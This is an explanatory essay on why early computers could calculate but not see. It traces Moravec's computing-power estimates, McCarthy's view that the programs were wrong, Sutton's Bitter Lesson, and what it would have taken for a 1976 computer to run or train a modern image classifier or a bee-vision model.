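# Human and machine pattern recognition, and how much of the gap is computing power

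## Why machines that could calculate could not see

Pattern recognition means assigning an input, such as an image or a sound, to a kind or an individual despite changes in how it appears. People do it when they tell a cup from a bowl or pick out a friend's voice on a bad telephone line. Many animals also do it well, but computers did it badly for most of their history. By the mid-1960s they could prove theorems and play a good game of checkers, yet for decades afterwards no program could recognize the objects in an ordinary room.

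Researchers disagree about why machines that could calculate could not see. Some think the machines were too slow, others that they ran the wrong programs or had too little training, and a few that the comparison with people was unfair from the start. The dispute affects how researchers judge the distance between AI systems and human-level general ability, which means matching people across the full range of mental tasks. Those who think speed was the obstacle will measure that distance in computing power, but those who think ideas were missing will not.

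### Why recognition is hard

A camera gives a computer a grid of numbers, each standing for the brightness or colour of one point. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon University roboticist who had spent more than a decade trying to make robots steer by camera, put the count at about a million for a good-quality picture. Nothing in the grid marks where a cup ends and the table begins, and most of the numbers change when someone moves the cup or switches on a lamp.

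According to Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, the core of the problem is that a single object can cast an infinite number of different images on the eye as its position, pose, lighting and background vary. Just a hundred positions, ten sizes, a hundred viewing angles and ten kinds of lighting make a million different images of one cup against the same background. A program has to recognise the same cup in all of them and still distinguish it from a similar bowl. Arithmetic is easier in this respect because a 7 typed at a keyboard reaches the program as the same code every time. People recognise an object within about a tenth of a second, according to earlier experiments cited in *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* (2014).

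Pinto and colleagues showed how much of the difficulty lies in this variation. They wrote a deliberately crude program that imitates only the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex. It responds to edges at 16 orientations and six degrees of fineness, but it has no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, angle or size. They tested it on Caltech101, then a standard test with photographs in 102 categories, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The program scored 61% after 15 training pictures per category and 67% after 30, matching or beating most of the leading systems of the day.

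The researchers suspected that a program could do well on the test without recognising objects in any useful sense, because the photographs were mostly composed shots and the backgrounds tended to go with the category. They therefore built an apparently easier test with only two categories, cars and planes, and used computer models of the objects to vary position, size and pose by controlled amounts. As the variation grew, the program's score fell to 50%, which is chance level for two categories. This made the task harder for the program than sorting photographs into 102 categories. Raising the number of training images per category from 100 to 1,530 brought only mild gains, such as 2.7% at one level of variation.

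### The early record

Few people expected this trouble in the 1960s. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes early programs that played checkers, proved geometry theorems, solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests and even recognised letters of the alphabet. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, declared in 1961 that a new era was about to begin.

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), assigned the laboratory's summer workers to build part of a visual system. The plan in Papert (1966), *The Summer Vision Project*, was to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. In July the scenes would contain non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background.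 In August the group would move on to objects such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

Papert's memo asked for "a significant part of a visual system" and hoped for a landmark in pattern recognition, so its reputation for promising to solve vision in one summer is a little unfair. But the schedule allowed only a few weeks to get from recognizing bricks to recognizing cups, which took the field decades. In December 1970, Minsky and Papert were still asking the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on vision. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* gave "The Vision Project" its own section.

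Early robots showed how hard it was for computers to see. The first systems to join a camera to a mechanical arm worked with bright blocks on a dark tabletop. According to Moravec, they could find and grab a block only sometimes, even though they ran on more powerful computers than those that had handled chess and calculus. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the research institute SRI around 1970, needed surroundings with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects, and took about an hour to find a block and a ramp. The Stanford Cart, which Moravec worked on until its retirement in 1980, could cross a cluttered room, but it needed about 15 minutes of computing before each one-metre move. The crossing took about five hours, or one battery charge.

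Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that results had been most disappointing in seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, the things people do most naturally. Chess programs played at a good amateur level, and an MIT system did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields. Vision programs could manage jobs such as checking whether a screw was on the end of a shaft.

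The machines behind these results were slow, and stayed slow for longer than one might expect. The older measure of computing power is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Moravec (1998) estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that detecting an edge at one point of a picture takes about 100 instructions, so a 1 MIPS machine needs about 100 seconds to look for edges across a million-point picture.

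According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, AI programs had roughly one MIPS of computing power from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously over those years, but laboratories bought cheaper ones, so the power available to each program barely changed. Researchers used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the late 1980s. Chess was the main exception, because its prestige attracted large companies and designers of special-purpose machines. The power available to ordinary AI programs began to rise only in the 1990s, reaching 10 MIPS on a personal computer in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997.

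### Moravec's paradox

The best-known statement of the mismatch comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility (quoted in Narayanan, 2026, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). Minsky and the roboticist Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the same decade, but the mismatch became known as Moravec's paradox.

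Moravec used evolution to explain why machines that could calculate could not see. He argued that animals have had to see and move to survive for about a billion years, and that large parts of the human brain hold the results of that experience. These skills don't impress people because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and relies on the older, unconscious machinery. People are still bad at it, which makes it seem difficult but also means that a machine can match them without great ability.

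In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception. To illustrate the gap in arithmetic, he compared a computer that calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places in 1989 with William Shanks, who published 707 digits in 1873 after several years of work by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong.

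Moravec contrasted perception and movement with particular other abilities, and he gave a reason for the difference. People now often use the name "Moravec's paradox" for a looser claim, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. This claim fails on simple examples, since tic-tac-toe is easy for both and predicting stock prices is hard for both. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) states a more careful version, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

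### Four explanations

Recent work comparing machines with brains mostly measures computation in FLOP and speed in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip that does a billion multiplications per second runs at a billion FLOP/s.

Running compute is the number of operations a finished system needs to perform a task. The Stanford Cart needed 15 minutes of computing at about 1 MIPS for each metre it travelled, or roughly 900 million instructions. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a system by learning from data. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech, and the computing for that learning is training compute. Developers do this computing once, however many copies of the program people use.

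Most systems that learn to see are now neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. A network for telling cars from planes takes in a picture as numbers and gives each possible answer a score. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the scores are right on labelled examples. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can pick out giraffes after seeing one in a picture book is more sample-efficient than a program that needs a thousand photographs to do as well.

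Moravec himself blamed a lack of computing power, because brains devote an enormous amount of computation to seeing, far more than the machines of the time could do. If he was right, machine vision should improve about as fast as the hardware, without needing a major discovery. He thought the record up to 1998 fitted this prediction. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a patch of grey shading at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS, while 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a rough sense of the space around a robot.

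John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the machines had the wrong programs. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas were sure to produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy's joke that the field was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins. On this view, running the old programs on a faster computer would mostly produce the same wrong answers sooner. Progress should come in jumps, when somebody has a better idea, and that idea should also work on older machines, though more slowly. McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to AI might well include the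 million-fold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

A third group of researchers points to too little training. An animal learns from a constant stream of sights and sounds, and it begins with innate structure, which its nervous system gets from its genes before any experience. An early vision program had only what its programmers thought to write down. The passage in *Mind Children* about a billion years of experience fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Moravec's own, since evolution can provide training as well as fast, efficient circuits. If this explanation is right, faster computers should help when programs use the extra speed to learn from more data, but help little when programs are still written by hand. In practice, this is hard to separate from the computing-power view, because learning from many examples also takes a fast machine. Moravec noticed the connection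 in the 1990s. At 10 MIPS, programs that read print had relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

The last explanation is that the comparisons are unfair or selective. Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting, and other critics object to the tests used to compare people and machines. If they are right, faster computers should close some gaps and leave others open, but how hard a task is for people should not predict which ones close. The size of a gap should also depend heavily on who chose the test. The crude program of Pinto and colleagues is a small example. In 2008 it was among the best vision systems in the world on Caltech101, but it did very poorly on a test using cars and planes.

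## The view that machines lacked computing power

Moravec gave the fullest early statement of the computing-power explanation in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), an essay he wrote in May 1976 while working on the Stanford Cart. He estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than a human brain, and he thought electronics could close the gap within ten years.

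### Animals, aeroplanes and shortcuts

Moravec was confident partly because he counted several separate origins of intelligence among animals. A single origin might have depended on a very unlikely accident. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with a simple net of nerves and no brain. Octopuses have since evolved large brains and image-forming eyes independently. Moravec describes a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. It repeatedly probes the bowl and retreats to its lair, then finally grips the bowl, pulls the cork and eats the lobster. Crows and ravens are also clever, and birds do their harder learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack.

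All these animals evolved by trial and error, with each new part building on older ones. Engineers can work the same way and also have foresight and shared ideas, so Moravec expected them to produce intelligence much faster. His argument is a fair reason to think that intelligent machines are possible, but a weaker reason to think they are easy to build, because each of these animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years from an ancestor that already had nerve cells.

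Moravec's main analogy was flight, with the engine standing for computing power and aerodynamics for clever programming. He argued that people knew from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible, but lacked a good enough engine. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight, whereas with enough power, in Moravec's view, even a shingle will fly. Engineers worked out the finer points of lift and turbulence once they had crude aeroplanes to learn from, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed birds.

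The analogy holds only if researchers already have a program that would work on a faster computer. Moravec wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed. In chess, a program can look at more moves. For the cup that casts a million different images, a program could store them all and compare each one with the camera's picture, point by point. At 1 MIPS, with one instruction per point, checking one picture against all the stored images would take about 12 days, while a machine a million times faster would need one second. But the stored images all share one background, so the method would have difficulty if somebody moved the cup to a different table.

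Moravec's case depends least on analogy where it concerns the daily work of research. He complained that weak machines forced people to hunt for more efficient methods "even where there is no evidence that they exist". In the popular version of the essay, he gave his own program as an example. It computed only what it needed to track objects between pictures, but still took several minutes per picture. He often had to process tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, which took hours. Some promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so a test would have taken days or weeks. One was to take pictures at much shorter intervals than every two feet. This needed very little extra programming and was almost certain to help, but he could not reasonably try it.

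Moravec thought so few colleagues agreed with him because admitting the shortage of computing power might make AI look impractical and reduce its funding, and because there seemed to be nothing anyone could do about it. He also accused influential people in the field of snobbery, saying they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and hoped to find the laws of intelligence first. He wondered where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for the universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

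### The 1976 calculation

Moravec got his figure of a million by comparing human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which carried out about a million instructions per second. He measured work in simple operators, small calculations that a program repeats at every point of a picture. One operator subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding points from each point's brightness, leaving only the abrupt changes.

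The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a million-point picture, renewed about ten times a second. Biologists had found that thin layers of neurons near the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, act much like these operators. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as one such layer. If all of it computes at the same rate as the retina, it applies 1,000 operators to each picture, or 10,000 a second.

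A carefully hand-written program on the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a gap of 1.6 million. Moravec accepted that a computer need not apply every operator to every part of every picture, so he divided the gap by ten and rounded the result down to 100,000.

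He checked this with a calculation for the whole brain that had nothing to do with vision. It used a measure from information theory, in which a device that can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t has a power of

log₂(N) / t bits per second.

In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ commands on one of 2⁴ internal registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Allowing for the many instruction sequences that lead to the same result reduced the figure to about 8.5 million. For the brain, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The ratio of brain to PDP-10 is between 1.5 million and 5 million, depending on which PDP-10 figure one uses, and he called it about a million.

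Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, argued that the two results agree because the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so a 100,000-fold gap for vision implies a million-fold gap for the whole brain. The agreement depends on a tenfold allowance that he chose himself and on generous rounding, which makes it less impressive than it looks. The information measure also counts how unpredictably a device changes, whether or not the changes accomplish anything. Moravec later rejected this way of counting when someone else used it.

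He thought the gap would close quickly because computing was getting cheaper so fast. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and a million of these would roughly match a brain. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper by about 1986, which would bring the price of human-level power down to $1 million.

### The retina as a yardstick

By the 1980s Moravec had a better starting point. Researchers understood the retina well, and robot-vision programs did similar work, so he could ask how much computing it would take to get the retina's results without counting what its neurons did. The best-known version is from 1998. The human retina sends out about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it renews them about ten times a second. At about 100 instructions per detection, matching the retina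 takes:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, matching the brain's overall behaviour would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, and took their close match as support for the estimate.

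This is a weak check, because nobody has measured what share of Kasparov's brain went into chess. A brain capable of 10 billion MIPS that used 1/3,000 of its power for the game would fit the result just as well. The comparison also assumes that Deep Blue's search and Kasparov's thinking used computing power equally well, although Kasparov considered far fewer positions.

The other weak point is the extrapolation from retina to brain, which Moravec himself called "risky" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. It drew criticism in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), a set of objections with his replies. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the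 retina. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but it implies a lower figure, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.) He also offered an estimate from the wiring of the cortex. About 100 trillion links between groups of neurons, each carrying 100 signals a second, come to 10 billion MIPS if every signal takes one instruction, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec defended volume as a measure of computing power on evolutionary grounds. One large neuron needs about as much material and energy as two half its size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. He granted that the retina's need to be thin and transparent might make it unusually dense or unusually sparse. He saw little value in counting signals, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it", although he had counted neurons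 switching on and off in 1976.

The estimate also depends on how closely a program copies the brain. Divided among 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. Moravec's number is for an efficient program that gets the same results as whole groups of neurons without copying their parts. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) accepted that a neuron-by-neuron copy would need more power, "maybe a lot", and that a more abstract imitation would need less. He allowed that humanlike intelligence might be possible on existing computers, as McCarthy believed, though writing the program could take geniuses several lifetimes. He thought this was preposterous for seeing and hearing, because the raw data from eyes and ears was enough to overwhelm any computer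 of the time.

This concession matters because, if a cleverer program can do the same job with less computing power, the amount a machine needs depends on the programmer as well as on the brain.

### How the figures and dates moved

In 2004 Moravec wrote a short history of his own predictions. The table combines it with his earlier publications. The 1974 figures are as he recalled them thirty years later.

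| Year | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Expected machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, about 1984 |
| 1976 | Visual operators, and neurons switching | About 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million computer, about 1986 |
| 1978 | The same | About 1 trillion | $10 million computer, by the 21st century |
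| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer, 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer, in the 2020s |

Moravec's estimate of the required computing power rose a hundredfold in 24 years. It first rose tenfold when he based it on the retina. It rose tenfold again when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, which is about ten times Moravec's last figure if one FLOP counts as one instruction.

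Moravec's forecast dates slipped by about forty years, but much of the delay arose because he changed the question. In 1974 he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for one, and by the mid-1980s even a single supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he began asking when the power would be cheap. Between his 1976 and 1998 forecasts, the price he assumed for the machine fell a thousandfold and the power he thought it needed rose a hundredfold. The combined factor of 100,000 accounts for 25 years at the rate he assumed in 1976, with costs falling tenfold every five years. Most of the remaining delay arose because he had expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, and his 1998 chart shows that this took about twenty.

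### Was power really setting the pace?

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would not show that a lack of computing power had held AI back. Moravec's evidence for that claim was that robots and programs had improved as their computers did. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, and by 1998 they were driving across the country.

Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting all improved with faster machines, but the economist Robin Hanson thought these were favourable cases. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to be the limit there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Faster machines need not help much with that. Hanson also thought the view had an awkward consequence, since if the power of each researcher's computer determines how fast AI progresses, funders should fire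 most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec modeled what would happen if funders spent less on researchers and more on their computers. He assumed that 1,000 researchers have 100 MIPS each, that the cost of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Under these assumptions, the hardware is ready in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on their computers, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He also granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and that human intuition draws on terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second. These concessions leave a narrower claim, that more computing power would have helped most under the conditions of 1998. This claim is easier to believe, and it is compatible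 with machines also lacking the necessary programs and training.

Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, made a related point about Japan's fifth-generation computer project. The project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, but it achieved little. Duch thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most of the field believed. Nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that computers had started out a hundred million times short of the human brain.

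### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known later form of the view comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that seventy years of AI research shows that general methods that use more computation win in the end, and by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in their own knowledge of the subject, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. But computing keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built system stops improving, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes it.

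Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov while most computer chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later in Go, search combined with learning from self-play made earlier efforts to encode human knowledge irrelevant. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks that learn most of what they use have replaced programs designed to look for edges or cylinder-like shapes.

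These are real examples, but they relied on more human knowledge than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue's builders gave it a large database of openings and endgames, and consulted grandmasters when tuning how it scored positions. The vision networks use convolution, a human design that applies the same small detector at every position in the picture. Sutton mentions this but treats it as a minor exception. Convolution adds little knowledge compared with what earlier programs contained, but it builds in the assumption that a cup on the left is the same kind of thing as a cup on the right.

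Unlike Moravec's argument, The Bitter Lesson is a claim about methods as well as machines. Sutton does not estimate the brain's computing power or say how much power machines should need to match people. He singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as they get more computing power, and he expects a program full of human discoveries to level off even on a very fast computer. So in one sense the old programs were wrong, as McCarthy said, but Sutton thinks that adding more human insight about the world would have been the wrong way to fix them.

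Moravec was right that vision needed far more computing power than the field had, but wrong about which programs would make the best use of it. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s that had produced simple demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. In 1998 he still thought more specialised ways of organising control and learning were much better for robots.

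About a week after Sutton's essay, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*. He granted that many of Sutton's examples were good, but he connected the argument with a belief common among newcomers to AI, that applying large amounts of computing to learning networks is better than designing specialised structures. Sutton does not think that just any learning system will do, either. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, as a dead end. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised the objection as follows: these models cannot learn on the job, so they will need a new design however far developers scale them up.

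## The view that machines lacked the right programs

The view that programs were the main obstacle is as old as the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* to get funding for the workshop that popularized the term. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

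In 1976, McCarthy still thought that machines lacked the right programs, even though computers were much faster by then. Moravec was asking for another million-fold increase in computing power. According to *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, even a billion-fold increase, a thousand times what Moravec wanted, might not be enough.

McCarthy held this view for the rest of his career. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them", which covers the machines he and Moravec had argued about. He also argued that, in general, if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mental mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. In chess, he wrote, Deep Blue made up for a missing mechanism with millions of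 times as much computation, and he expected later programs to play at a human level with far less. Go programs were still very bad in 2007. McCarthy thought this was because they could not do as people do and divide a position into smaller parts, analyse each one and then work out how the parts interact.

Under this rule, any success a faster machine achieves by doing more computation is a sign of missing understanding, so no result could count against the rule. Computer Go did not clearly prove either man right. The programs that beat the best players used a new method, as McCarthy would have expected, but they learned from huge numbers of games on very powerful computers, and nobody had to program them to divide the board.

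Moravec had written that networks of neurons must have overwhelming advantages, since nearly all animals have them. McCarthy called this fallacious, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer could. If he was right, there may be ways of seeing that need much less computation than the brain uses, and an estimate of the brain's computing power is an estimate of what would be enough, not of the minimum.

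McCarthy conceded that Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power might be on the shortest path to AI. This is consistent with the view that machines lacked the right programs, because a program that could run on a slow machine may still be much easier to discover on a fast one.

### Two days for one picture

McCarthy called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and he used Moravec's own figures for the visual system and the PDP-10 to make the point. On those figures, a full analysis of one million-point picture would take:

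1,000 operators × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

On the KL-10, a newer model, it would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. Anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision could have demonstrated it by running it over a weekend.

This is McCarthy's best argument, because it distinguishes a slow program from one that does not work. If a program had correctly described a cluttered room after 44 hours, Moravec would have had strong evidence that only speed was missing. Nobody produced such a program, probably because nobody knew which 1,000 operators to apply. Moravec had estimated how much computation the visual cortex does on each picture but had not identified the operations it performs.

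Moravec could fairly have answered that research takes more than one picture. Testing a single change on 30 pictures, at 44 hours each, would take about eight weeks, and a researcher who can test six ideas a year may never find the right operators. Memory was also a problem, because a million-point picture, even with four points packed into each word, would nearly fill the 262,144 words the PDP-10 could address. These limits would have made a solution hard to find, but Moravec had said that solutions were already known, and repeated the claim word for word in 1978.

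### A modern classifier on a 1976 computer

Programs that recognise objects well now exist, so we can work out how well a 1976 computer could have run one. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) describes a neural network, EfficientNet-B0, that is small enough for a phone. It sorts pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first choice is right 77.1% of the time, and the right answer is among its top five choices 93.3% of the time.

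For each picture, the network carries out 0.39 billion steps in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives about 0.8 billion FLOP, or roughly a billion. On a machine that does a million operations per second, this takes:

1,000,000,000 operations ÷ 1,000,000 per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

A real PDP-10 would have needed longer, because multiplication was one of its slower instructions. Even so, 17 minutes is about as long as the Stanford Cart took to travel each metre. The network also uses about 20,000 operations for each point of the picture, fewer than the 160,000 Moravec allowed for in the hypothetical 44-hour analysis.

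So McCarthy was right in this case. With the finished network, a computer of 1976 could have recognised objects far better than any program of its time. But the network only names the main object in a photograph, which is a small part of human vision. Processing a moving scene at the eye's ten pictures a second would also take 10,000 PDP-10s, so Moravec's complaint in *Ripples and Puddles* about the amount of data from eyes and ears is still valid.

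The PDP-10's memory would also be a constraint. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its connection strengths. At eight bits each, four to a word, they would take up about five times the available memory, so the machine would have to fetch them from disk in batches. Smaller networks would fit. *E-ConvNeXt* (2025) lists a cut-down version of MobileNet, another network for phones, with 0.46 million parameters and 0.07 billion FLOP per picture. This version would fill less than half the memory and need little more than a minute per picture, though it makes many more mistakes than EfficientNet-B0.

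The result is very different for training. Nobody wrote EfficientNet-B0's 5.3 million parameters by hand. A computer found them by running the network on labelled photographs and then working backwards through it to see how each connection should change. This takes about three times as much computation per picture as running the network. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) gives a standard training schedule for networks of this family, with about 1.28 million photographs and 350 passes through all of them:

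3 billion FLOP × 1.28 million pictures × 350 passes ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That would take about 40,000 years at a million operations per second. The largest scientific computers of 1978, which Moravec said were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10, would have taken about 400 years. The machine Moravec wanted, a million times as fast as a PDP-10, would have taken 16 days.

Running and training therefore have to be judged separately. A 1976 computer had enough power to run a useful object recogniser, slowly, but it fell short by a factor of about a million when it came to producing one by learning. (It also lacked the photographs, since nobody in 1976 had a million labelled pictures in digital form.)

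McCarthy might have replied that learning from a million photographs is a wasteful way to get a program, and that people who understood vision would need far less computation. Better design does save a lot of computation. ResNet-50, a well-known 2016 network, needs 11 times as many operations per picture as EfficientNet-B0 and is slightly less accurate. In *CPUBone*, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) removed between 23% and 45% of the operations from two standard building blocks just by splitting one layer into two independent halves.

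But these improvements did not come from understanding alone. Tan and Le found the layout of EfficientNet-B0 with an automated search for designs that were accurate and needed little computation. Half a century after McCarthy's comments, nobody has written by hand a program that recognises a thousand kinds of object as well as this network does. The evidence supports his claim that the machines were fast enough better than it supports his hope that people would work out the programs by thinking.

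### A model bee that scans

Insects are a good test of how far a clever method can replace computing power. Moravec's 1978 chart gave a bee roughly a hundred times the computing power of a PDP-10, about the same as a Cray supercomputer. Yet no Cray of the time could match a bee at finding its way around a meadow. Bees can learn to distinguish patterns and even photographs of human faces, and some experiments suggest they learn whole categories of image.

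MaBouDi and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, built a computer model of the bee's visual system to find out how much bees gain by moving. Bees fly close to a pattern and scan it before they choose. The model imitates this by taking in five overlapping patches of a picture, one after another, as if the bee were flying sideways at 10 centimetres a second.

Each patch falls on a simulated eye with 5,625 light sensors. The signals pass through two layers of model neurons to a third layer of only 50 neurons. Each neuron in the third layer collects signals from all five moments of the scan, delayed so that they arrive together. It can therefore respond to a bar at a particular angle moving in a particular direction. The movement turns a pattern spread out in space into a short sequence that a few neurons can handle.

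The researchers first showed the model 50,000 short scans of flowers and natural scenes without any reward. During this stage, the model strengthened connections between neurons that were active together and adjusted the inhibitory connections among the 50 neurons so that they came to respond to different things. The researchers then used simulated reward and punishment to teach it to choose between pairs of patterns. This training changed only the connections to a single output neuron, whose firing rate gave the model's preference.

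In the main test, 20 simulated bees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, where guessing would be right half the time. The results depended heavily on how they scanned:

| Scanning method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No movement | 60% |
| Whole pattern, normal speed | 63% |
| Three times normal speed | 70% |
| Lower half only, normal speed | at least 96% |
| Lower left corner only, normal speed | at least 98% |

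Real bumblebees also tend to scan the lower part of these patterns. The model had the same number of neurons in every row, so the gain from 63% to 96% came entirely from looking in a better place, which is the kind of improvement McCarthy had in mind. With random connections in its visual layers instead of trained ones, the model could not tell the two signs apart, so it needed the training as well as the movement.

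MaBouDi and colleagues then reduced the number of neurons in the third layer. With 36 neurons, the model still did better than chance on the two signs, on mirrored spirals and on a pair of human faces. With 16, it still did so on the signs and spirals but not on the faces.

A 1976 computer could have run the model. By a rough count, which leaves out the learning centre and the simulation of individual nerve pulses, one scan takes fewer than a million multiplications. A PDP-10 could have done these in seconds, and one pass through the 50,000 training scans would have taken days or weeks. But the model's tasks are easy compared with ImageNet. It chooses between two flat patterns at a fixed distance, while EfficientNet-B0 chooses among 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

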